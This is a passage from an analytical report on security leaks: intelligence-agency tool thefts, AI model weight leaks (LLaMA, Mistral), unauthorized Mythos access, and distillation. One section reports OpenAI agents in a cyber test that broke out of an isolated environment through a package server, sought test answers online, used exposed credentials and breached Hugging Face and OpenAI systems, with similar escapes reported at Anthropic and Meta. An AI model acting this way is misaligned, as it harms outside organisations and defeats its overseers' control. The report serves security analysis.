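| Martin | almost 20 years | Kaspersky, according to Politico |
| Army storage | unknown | UpGuard |

In nine of the eleven cases, someone outside the custodian raised the first publicly known alarm, and in the other two nobody has said who did. The Shadow Brokers case may be a partial exception, because the NSA reportedly knew early on that someone had left tools exposed.

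Organizations in general do better than that. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, covered in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), 52 percent of organizations first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, 34 percent heard from an outside party, and 14 percent heard from the attacker. Famous cases overstate the role of outsiders because companies seldom publicize the intruders they catch early, though Mandiant's sample also leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed.

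Intruders in Mandiant's cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, but the median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers. In cases involving one stealthy backdoor, the average was 393 days. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, they can no longer see how it began.

Capital One could reconstruct what the intruder had taken because its logs went back at least to January 1. If it had deleted logs after 90 days, it would have lost those for March 22 around June 20, almost a month before the tip arrived. The tip reached the right people because, as Martini describes, the bank had an email address for outsiders to report security problems. Such an address costs very little, and outsiders are often the first to notice a breach.

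### Preventing the loss and limiting the harm

Some controls keep material from getting out, while others make it less useful to whoever has it. The patch for EternalBlue is the clearest example of the second kind. Similarly, when Microsoft disabled the stolen signing key, the tokens the group had forged with it stopped working.

According to Martini, Capital One had encrypted some of the most sensitive details, such as Social Security numbers, or replaced them with meaningless stand-ins before the theft. That is probably why the theft exposed a US Social Security number or Canadian social insurance number for only about one in a hundred people affected.

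Protection built into the data works even if the owner never learns of the theft, while a patch or a cancelled key helps only after someone discovers and reports it. The NSA learned of its loss in time to warn Microsoft, but the CIA did not learn of its own in time to warn anyone before WikiLeaks' announcement.

A patch also depends on other people installing it, whereas the custodian of a stolen key can cancel it alone. Some hospitals had not installed Microsoft's patch before WannaCry.

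### Hindsight

Capital One's failure looks much more forgivable when judged by what people knew in 2018. A reviewer at the bank would have faced a large cloud system with more than 700 storage folders, and would have had no reason to start with the firewall, whose IAM role we now know was the one that mattered.

This objection is strongest against advice that depends on guessing where the attack will come from. A rule that removes unused permissions from every role would have covered the firewall even if no one had predicted the theft. Rules that require a second factor on every account or an expiry date on every key work the same way.

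Custodians had also received warnings. The CIA's Task Force admitted that the agency had been slow to adopt safeguards "that we knew were necessary" after breaches at other US agencies. The Capital One intruder used a technique that gets a server to send requests on an outsider's behalf. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission quoted by American Banker, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren said that security experts had publicly discussed Amazon's exposure to this technique for five years and that Google and Microsoft had already dealt with the problem. The senators argued that Amazon therefore shared some responsibility (Office of Sen. Ron Wyden, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*).

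If they were right, competitors' clouds had a useful control at the time. Capital One could not have switched it on at Amazon, although it could have limited the role's permissions. Amazon replied that it gave customers clear guidance on the danger. According to SecureWorld, Amazon also promised to start scanning the internet for customers' misconfigured firewalls, which suggests it could have done more before the theft.

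### Attackers who would have switched routes

A control that blocks one step of an attack can still fail to protect the data if the attacker would have found another way in. According to The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, Amazon made this argument about the technique the senators criticized, saying the intruder could have used a number of other methods given the access already gained.

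Amazon had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is plausible, and it also supports least privilege. If the intruder had obtained the same role's credentials another way, the role would still have needed permission to read the files. Restrictions close to the data are harder to bypass than restrictions at one of many entrances, because more of the possible routes pass through them. An intruder with a more powerful role would have bypassed both kinds of restriction.

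Some attackers switch targets instead. An indictment accused Thompson of taking data from Capital One and more than 30 other organizations (Justice Department, 2019). An intruder with that many victims would probably have passed over a better-protected bank. The criminals who stole data from Snowflake's customers also had passwords for many companies and didn't need to get into any particular one. A control that sends such attackers elsewhere protects the company that uses it but may do little to reduce the total number of victims.

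The Storm-0558 case is harder to judge because the group wanted particular people's email. If Microsoft had retired the 2016 signing key on schedule, the forged tokens would have failed, so the table lists this control as "would have stopped". But nobody knows how or when the group obtained the key. If it still had access to Microsoft's systems in 2023, it might have stolen the replacement. The rating is best supported if the theft dates back to 2021, as Microsoft suspects.

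### Rules that existed on paper

The NSA provides the strongest evidence that custodians fail to apply rules they already have. In response to the Snowden leak, it drew up 40 measures against insiders, and its director wanted all of them finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress that it had completed 34. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the most important measures and found that the NSA had carried out two effectively and two partially, but had not effectively carried out the other three.

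Two-person access to data centers was one of the partial successes. The inspectors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The three failures were in monitoring privileged users (those with more than normal access to the systems), reducing their number, and reducing the number of staff allowed to move data on removable media. The NSA took privileges away from some administrators, as FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported, but the inspectors found that both groups kept growing after the agency made users reapply.

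The NSA reported that it had finished reducing the number of privileged users and the number of people allowed to use removable media, but it had no reliable starting count for either. It no longer had the spreadsheet it had used to count privileged users, and its list of people allowed to use removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the NSA compared the number of new applications for removable-media access with an estimate it could not support, and counted the difference as a reduction.

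The agency argued that it had acted urgently after a serious leak and that its measures together had reduced the risk. The inspectors accepted the urgency and agreed that some risks had fallen, but still wanted a plan with measurable goals. Both Pho and Martin kept taking secrets home after the program began.

In 2019, Defense One reported that the NSA's own inspector general had found data centers without proper two-person controls and removable media that staff had not properly scanned for viruses. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) repeated both findings almost nine years after Snowden. The office listed 677 recommendations that the agency had not fully carried out, 32 of them more than five years old. It did not say how many sites had failed, so the findings show that these problems persisted but not how widespread they were.

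By 2024 all nine of the NSA's information security areas had reached at least the second level of a federal maturity scale, according to AFCEA. That level means an organization has defined its policies, procedures and strategies, but it doesn't show that people follow them.

At the CIA, responsibility was the larger problem. The Task Force wrote that no single officer had the power to ensure every system was secure, so nobody was accountable when one wasn't. The agency reviewed people with special privileges on its main network, but not developers with similar powers on mission systems, such as Schulte.

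In *Applying the Lessons from the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident*, Kabanov and Madnick (2021) studied the 2017 theft of data on 148 million people from the credit-reporting company Equifax. They mapped who was supposed to control whom and found 19 systemic failures across four levels of that hierarchy. If Equifax is typical, a missing control often results from failures higher in the hierarchy, and an organization that adds the control without fixing those failures may lose it again.

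Stronger outside supervision is one possible remedy. Wyden blamed the CIA's lapses partly on the fact that intelligence agencies are exempt from the cybersecurity directives that bind other federal agencies, according to CPO Magazine. Ending the exemption would let someone outside the CIA set its cybersecurity rules, but the NSA's experience suggests that inspection alone can leave the same fault unfixed for years. Capital One's regulator, the OCC, already had the power to fine the bank, yet it found that the bank had not corrected its deficiencies in time.

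## Leaks and break-ins at AI companies so far

AI companies have also had security failures, several with the same causes as the older ones. The weights of two well-known models became public after the companies shared them with outsiders. In other cases, people used a restricted model without obtaining its weights, or accessed documents, code and customer data related to one. In July 2026, AI models broke out of a test at OpenAI and into another company's systems.

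### LLaMA and the six weeks after its leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It published the code but sent the weights only to applicants it approved. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta's promise to decide "on a case-by-case basis" among researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Each approved applicant received a complete copy of the weights.

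A week later, on March 3, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent also share pieces of the files with others, so there is no central copy to take down. The files were also small by today's standards. At two bytes per weight, the largest model takes up 130 gigabytes, which takes about 17 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

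Outsiders had a version running within a day, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023). The later dates in the table come from an internal Google memo that Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

| Date in 2023 | Days after the leak | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 1 | A user ran the smallest model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. |
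| March 12 | 9 | A developer ran LLaMA, too slowly to be practical, on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap miniature computer. |
| March 13 | 10 | Stanford University released Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions. Another developer's code made such training possible within hours on one consumer graphics card. |
| March 18 | 15 | A developer ran LLaMA at a useful speed on a MacBook's ordinary processor. |
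| March 19 or 30 | 16 or 27 | A group from several universities released Vicuna, a chatbot that cost $300 to train. |
| April 3 | 31 | Researchers at Berkeley released Koala, which cost $100 to train. In more than half of comparisons, people preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. |

The memo gives March 19 for Vicuna, but it links to the developers' own announcement, whose address carries the date March 30.

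Two techniques account for most of this speed. One is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Using four bits per weight instead of sixteen shrinks LLaMA's smallest model from 14 gigabytes to 3.5, so it fits in a laptop's memory, but somewhat reduces its quality.

The other technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, makes further training cheap. Ordinary training adjusts every weight, while LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. A model's weights are stored in large tables, and one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might train two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and multiply them to get a correction for the whole table. The two thin tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer than the full table. People could also share the corrections without sharing Meta's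 weights, so according to the memo, Meta's licence did not apply to them.

It is harder to tell how much of this the leak caused. The memo says that much of the new work used the leaked weights, but Meta meant to approve university groups that applied for access, so some of them could have done the same work with permission. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Stanford held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. On March 28 the chip company Cerebras released models it had trained from scratch, and according to the memo, outsiders no longer depended on LLaMA after that. The leak may have brought their work forward by weeks rather than made it possible.

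The memo's author also argued that Google could not compete with free models, and so had a reason to stress how good they were. Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo, disagreed with it. The author conceded that Vicuna's evaluation, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, was suspect. The timeline is good evidence that a capable model becomes cheap to run and adapt very soon after its weights get out, but poor evidence that the adapted versions matched the best models of the day.

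Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its way of sharing models with researchers and sent takedown requests. One copy on GitHub went offline, but the torrent was still available days later. Analytics India Magazine reports that the leaker had left in the files a unique code meant to trace leaks, but that Meta had taken no visible action. A tracing code can't recover leaked files, though it can deter people who expect punishment and help a company decide whom to trust next time.

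In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how many researchers had received LLaMA's weights and how Meta had vetted them. The senators called the protections "seemingly minimal" and said Meta should have known that the model would spread (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers. That would have kept the weights in one place, though the senators accepted that some research needs the full model.

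The actual harm they cited was modest. Someone had used LLaMA to write dating profiles and run automated conversations on Tinder, and the model would write a scam letter that ChatGPT refused to. The other harms they listed, from spam to cybercrime, were predictions.

### The Mistral leak

The French company Mistral lost a model in a similar way. On or about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model was so good that people began to guess where it came from. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most early tests the model equalled or beat the best one Mistral had released openly, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better.

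Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat. The leaked files were a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2 and had distributed "quite openly" to selected customers. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster consider crediting Mistral, but did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files.

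He could joke about the leak because Mistral gave away some of its models anyway and said it had made good progress since. A company that thought its leaked model was dangerous would have been much worse off and no more able to undo the leak. The quantization gave little protection either. Someone soon posted a dequantized version, which didn't recover the lost precision but was easier to train further.

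### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

RAND counts one known leak, arguably two, referring to LLaMA and Mistral. It does not say which is arguable, but it is presumably Mistral's, because the leaked copy was old and compressed and better models existed. Yet *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

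The two statements are compatible because a leak isn't always a theft. Mistral gave the files to a customer, whose employee published them. Meta gave them to approved researchers, and the identifying code suggests that one of them, or someone using that person's copy, published them. Nobody is known to have broken into either company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* itself mentions theft and leakage as separate ways that weights can get out of a company's control.

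The distinction between leaks and break-ins matters for choosing defences. Encrypting storage, monitoring networks and vetting staff would not have helped Meta or Mistral, because both sent complete copies of their models to computers they didn't control. The distinction matters much less for the consequences, since the public could run LLaMA just as easily as if it had been stolen in a break-in.

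The finding of "no confirmed, publicly documented" theft also does not rule out theft, because a thief who publishes nothing may go unnoticed, as the CIA's Task Force warned. If a state copied a frontier model, its rivals would see only that the state's models had improved, which could have other causes. The 2026 incidents described below have not changed the finding, because no one publicly reported a loss of weights in any of them.

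### Using Claude Mythos without a copy

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company let twelve named partners and about 40 other organizations use the model for defensive work, without giving any of them the weights.

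Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that unauthorized people had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, both relay its account:

- The users belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord that gathers information about unreleased models.
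- One person involved worked for a contractor of Anthropic's and had access through that job.
- The group guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, which it knew partly from data stolen earlier from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training work.
- It had used the model regularly ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and described its motive as curiosity.

Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are strong evidence that the group could use the model in April. They are weaker evidence of when the group started using it and what it did between then and the demonstration. On those points, Bloomberg relied at least partly on the group's word.

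Anthropic confirmed much less. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of effects on its core systems or of access beyond that vendor. According to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had reported by April 28 that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns of this kind. Revoking the access implies that someone had it, so Anthropic in effect admitted the central claim, but not the guessed address, the first-day access or the link to Mercor. The bulletin puts the number of users at three, citing press reports, and gives April 14 as the release date, a week after Anthropic's announcement.

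David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is a good argument, and it applies to any programme of this size. He then concluded that if a random online group had got in, China had too. Easy access does mean that a capable state could have got in, but he offered no evidence that one did.

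Because the weights stayed with Anthropic, it could end the access, which Meta and Mistral could not do. Until it did, the outsiders could use the ability the company was trying to restrict. Anthropic could not cut them off before it knew about them, and the public account suggests that it learned of the problem from journalists, at least 14 days after it began.

### Documents, code and customer data

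The remaining leaks involved neither weights nor the use of a restricted model. Some exposed know-how, which an AI company may want to protect almost as much as its weights.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that someone had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but not the public, because the breach involved no customer or partner information. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but no outsider could question that judgment until the Times report, more than a year later.

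Such a forum is hard to guard because many people are meant to read it. RAND's 2026 report on research know-how adds that ideas can leak even through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A limit on outbound data that would stop terabytes of weights would let a few pages of text through.

Anthropic leaked information twice within a week without any break-in. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that nearly 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The files were in the system Anthropic used to manage its website, which made every upload public unless someone marked it private. Many were discarded banners and logos, but others included plans for a private retreat for chief executives and drafts describing an unreleased model, which Anthropic announced two weeks later as Mythos.

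Anthropic closed public access to the files after Fortune magazine, which broke the story, alerted the company. It blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" (the settings of its content management system) and said the files were unrelated to its core infrastructure or customers. But unlike Amazon's storage, the system did not make files private by default, and with thousands of uploads, someone will forget to change the setting.

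Five days after that report, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool. Companies normally release such tools in a form that computers can run but people can't easily read. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that this release also included the original code, about 500,000 lines in 1,900 files. Someone noticed the code and posted about it on the social network X.

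The release contained the "harness", the software that directs how the model uses other tools and sets some of its limits. It contained no weights, and Anthropic said that it contained no customer data or credentials. Competitors could learn from the harness, but Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, worried more that the code might reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work and so help a skilled attacker get around its safeguards. Nobody has publicly shown that the code helped an attacker do this.

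Paz thought someone had bypassed the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this and called the leak a packaging mistake. If Anthropic is right, the checks ran as usual and still missed half a million lines of code. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in much the same way in February 2025, so the company had 13 months to add a check for this kind of error.

The worst exposures for customers revealed their own conversations. In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet with no password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz reported the exposure.

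Much the same happened in October 2026 at 302.ai, an aggregator that gives its customers access to AI models from many companies. The news site Cybernews found its cloud storage open. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) counts 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives the same number and adds that the files included business documents. Fadilpašić's (2026) headline, *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, gives a slightly higher total. Nobody confirmed any malicious access, but this is weak evidence that none occurred unless the company kept logs that would have recorded it.

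Someone who uses a well-protected model through a poorly protected aggregator is only as safe as the aggregator, and the company that made the model may never see the problem.

A survey that Wiz published in November 2025 suggests that slips like these are common. Wiz searched GitHub for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, belonging to companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. It found genuine secrets from 65 percent of the companies. Some could have given a stranger access to private models or training data. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company or got no answer.

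The figure counts companies rather than keys, so a firm with one forgotten key in an old project counts as much as one with dozens. Most firms on the list also don't train frontier models. Still, the survey is better evidence than a collection of famous cases, because Wiz began with a fixed list of companies rather than those already known to have failed. Leaving a warning unanswered is a separate fault from leaking the key.

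### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models used exposed keys of this kind. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) inside isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection.

The agents' one remaining connection to the internet was through an internal server that fetched software packages for them to install. They exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had first done this during training in late May, and a team at the company had seen signs of it. But the people who handled a security problem with the same server on July 5 did not understand what those signs meant. They rebuilt the server, testing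 resumed, and by July 8 the agents were online again.

OpenAI's agents searched Hugging Face for the answers to their test. On July 10, an agent gathered 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed. The agents used these and some previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's production systems, where they collected more credentials. They also targeted OpenAI, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the breaches affected 41 Hugging Face servers and hundreds of secrets stored at OpenAI.

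Hugging Face, the victim, found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, which the company cancelled and replaced. The company found no sign that anyone had altered the public models on its site, and it did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and OpenAI connected it to the intrusion the next day.

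In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and stressed that the models had found previously unknown flaws. It later added that they had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University was less impressed, and said of such cases that "the front door was left open", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*. The descriptions fit different steps, since the agents needed real skill to leave OpenAI's network but only an exposed credential to enter several of the accounts they used afterwards.

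OpenAI did not mention any loss of weights in its summary, but the break-in has two implications for guarding them. First, one poorly protected machine that can connect to the outside can undermine a network's isolation, so a cap on outbound data has to cover helper servers as well as the storage that holds the weights. Second, a company can no longer assume that an exposed key will go unnoticed, because agents can search for keys without getting tired. OpenAI responded by locking away the weights of the model chiefly responsible, restricting internet access and tightening access to model weights.

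*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also escaped internal tests and hacked companies. *Enda en KI-modell hacket utenfor testmiljøet* (Mehammer, 2026) describes a case Meta disclosed in August, in which its most advanced coding model reportedly entered an unnamed company's systems and changed things there.

### Which earlier failures these incidents repeat

| Incident | Closest earlier failure | Main difference |
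|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Mistral | Chinese groups copied NSA tools that the agency had probably used on computers it did not control. | Meta and Mistral chose to hand over complete copies. |
| Claude Mythos | Criminals entered Snowflake accounts with customers' real passwords. | The outsiders got the use of a model and no known copy of its weights. |
| OpenAI's forum | Storm-0558 read US officials' email. | OpenAI knew of the intrusion but did not announce it. |
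| Anthropic's unpublished files | The Army's storage answered anyone who had the address. | The system made files public by default. |
| Claude Code | Microsoft's researchers shared more than they meant to. | Anthropic had no link to disable once people had downloaded the code. |
| DeepSeek and 302.ai | The Army's storage was open to strangers. | The exposed data included customers' private conversations. |
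| Hugging Face break-in | Capital One's firewall passed an outsider's requests to places the outsider could not reach directly. | The intruder was the company's own product, and no person had told it to break in. |

The bank's firewall and OpenAI's package server were both trusted machines with more access than whoever was sending them requests, and in both cases the requester used that access as its own. Least privilege would have helped OpenAI less than the bank, because a package server has to reach the internet to do its job.

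OpenAI also repeated an organizational failure of the CIA's, in which different teams each had some of the warning signs and nobody put them together. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must be told about such signs and who can stop a test.

So far, nobody is publicly known to have sold a frontier model's weights, as Peter Williams sold exploits, or to have copied them out of resentment, as Joshua Schulte did with the CIA's tools. A simpler explanation than better security is that AI companies have had models this valuable for only a few years. Harold Martin took secrets home for almost two decades before anyone caught him. Better security could also be a reason, but the Wiz survey and Anthropic's repeated packaging mistake make that doubtful.

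## What follows a theft of weights, and how far the comparison with exploits holds

The agencies' losses suggest a simple argument: states lost their cyber weapons, so AI companies will lose their weights. It needs at least five premises:

1. The agencies protected their tools about as well as anyone can.
2. AI companies protect their weights no better.
3. Weights can get out by the same routes as hacking tools.
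4. Capable attackers want weights as much as they wanted the tools.
5. If some custodians have lost such files, every custodian eventually will.

The CIA and NSA had money, vetted staff and decades of practice, but CIA developers shared administrator passwords, and inspectors found unlocked server racks at the NSA even after the Snowden leaks. The leaks are therefore good evidence that rich, secretive organizations neglect basic precautions, but they do little to show that those precautions fail when followed.

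It is less clear how AI companies compare. Their known mistakes exposed drafts, source code and keys, and a company may guard its weights far more strictly than its website.

Model weights can be stolen in some of the same ways as exploits. An insider like Schulte or Williams is as dangerous to an AI company as to the CIA or Trenchant. But Chinese groups probably captured NSA tools while the agency was using them, and a company that runs its model only on its own machines doesn't take that risk.

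How much attackers want weights depends on their alternatives. A spy agency that wanted an exploit like EternalBlue in 2015 had to find, buy or steal one, whereas a state that wants a capable AI model in 2026 can download one that is only months behind the best.

The most doubtful step is from saying that weights can be stolen to saying that they will be. Outsiders know of some tools that leaked but not how many stayed secret, so they can't calculate how often tools leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five companies has a 5 percent chance every year of losing its best model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses its model within five years is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 percent. For any particular company it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The agencies' record makes it plausible that some company will eventually lose a model, but it doesn't show that any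 given company's defences are pointless.

### How weights differ from exploits

| | Exploit | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually small enough for any thumb drive | Up to terabytes |
| Copying | Instant and perfect | Perfect, but the first copy takes hours over a fast connection |
| Computing power to use it | An ordinary computer | At least one or two servers full of AI chips for a large model |
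| People who need the file | Developers, operators and sometimes several customers | Few, since most users need only the answers |
| Exposure through use | Each use may give the target a copy | The weights stay behind, but others can learn from the answers |
| Visibility of a theft | Often none until someone uses or publishes the exploit | Monitoring may notice the transfer, but later use can be invisible |
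| Loss of value | Falls as owners install the patch | Falls as better models appear and defences improve |

The differences in size and access favour the AI company. RAND notes that most work with weights doesn't require unrestricted read access to the whole file, so a company can let staff use a model through an interface that resists copying. A developer who maintains an exploit, by contrast, normally needs the code itself.

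After a theft, the company is in a worse position than the owner of a stolen exploit, because use of the stolen model may be harder to detect. An exploit leaves traces on the computers it attacks, which is how Lockheed Martin caught Jian. An attack planned with a stolen model may look like any other attack, and the victim may be unable to tell which model helped, or whether one did.

The last row of the table combines two kinds of value that fade at different speeds. A stolen model's commercial value depends on its lead over other models, which may last only months. The harm it can do depends on how well its targets are defended. A model that could break into a hospital's network in 2026 can still do so in 2028 if the hospital hasn't changed anything. And when a patch disables one exploit, whoever has a capable model can use the model to look for another.

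### Who could run a stolen model

A rough estimate shows how much computing power a thief needs. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, publishes the weights of its models. Its GLM-5.2 has 744 billion of them, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. The estimate assumes:

- one byte of storage per weight;
- chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, eight to a server, at a rent of $3 per chip per hour;
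- two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, the unit of text a model reads or writes;
- chips that achieve 30 percent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

The model takes up 744 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in one server. Two servers, with 16 chips in total, can hold it and leave memory free for running it. They cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for 30 days, and process about 3,200 tokens a second (16 × 0.3 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 744 × 10⁹)).

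In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute thought it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. On the assumptions above, an attempt that used all of them would take almost nine hours and cost a little over $400. The institute estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, so the assumptions are probably too pessimistic. One likely reason is that many large models use only some of their weights for each token.

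Frontier companies rarely publish the size of their models, but one five times as large as GLM-5.2 would need about 80 chips and $173,000 a month to run, still very little compared with the cost of training it. But making a thousand full-length attempts a day, even with a model the size of GLM-5.2, would take about 5,700 chips on the same assumptions. Computing power therefore limits how much a thief can do with a stolen model more than whether the thief can run it at all.

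A state with its own data centres could do both, probably within days or weeks. LLaMA ran on a stranger's computer within a day, but Meta had published the code to run it. Someone who stole only the weights of a closed model would first have to work out the architecture. Once the model ran, the state could use it for its own hacking and research, train other models on its answers without any company watching, and study it to find weaknesses in the version that customers use.

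A company could rent or buy the hardware just as easily, but selling access to a stolen model would be risky. When Mistral's model leaked, people noticed within days that it was unusually good and began to guess who had made it. A dishonest company would be safer using the stolen model privately to improve its own.

Criminals could afford the $35,000 a month. Moucka and the others who robbed Snowflake's customers collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms. Getting the weights would be much harder for criminals, unless they bought a copy second-hand. Coruna took about ten months to pass from its first known user to criminals. If a stolen model spread that slowly, free models would probably have caught up with it before criminals received it.

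After a public release, anyone could download the files, but few people own 16 AI chips. Most would use the model through a hosting service or wait for a compressed version. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. A hobbyist who couldn't run the leaked model would therefore soon have a different one with similar performance.

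### Free models a few months behind

If anyone can download a model almost as good as the best, a thief who steals the best one gains only the difference between them. Several organizations have tried to measure that difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. UK AISI tested it too, and Epoch AI compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks.

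| Source | What it measured | How far the open model trailed |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 on separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 on long attacks in simulated networks | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's hacking ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's overall ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | The best open models' general ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
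| Epoch AI | The newer GLM-5.3's hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

These results agree fairly well, although the tests differ and use some of the same closed models for comparison. The lags are somewhat shorter than the 6 to 12 months that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites from earlier research. UK AISI also measured a longer lag of 6 to 10 months for the open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

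A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI's average of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a stronger closed model, up to the eleventh of the 32 steps and then stalled. UK AISI didn't know whether the GLM model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

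The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, a stolen frontier model would keep its lead longer.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, lets a company copy a model's abilities without stealing any files. The company sends the other model a very large number of questions, records the answers and sometimes the reasoning, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. AI companies often distill their own models to make small ones that work almost as well as large ones, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

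In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the average exchange were 1,000 tokens long, at roughly four bytes per token, the exchanges would total about 64 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the size of GLM-5.2's weights. The answers would leave through the service Anthropic sells, so a cap on outbound data from its weight storage would not affect them.

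In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made much broader accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They wrote that the companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to conceal themselves and get past regional restrictions. The agencies recommended that American developers look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers to make those answers less useful for training.

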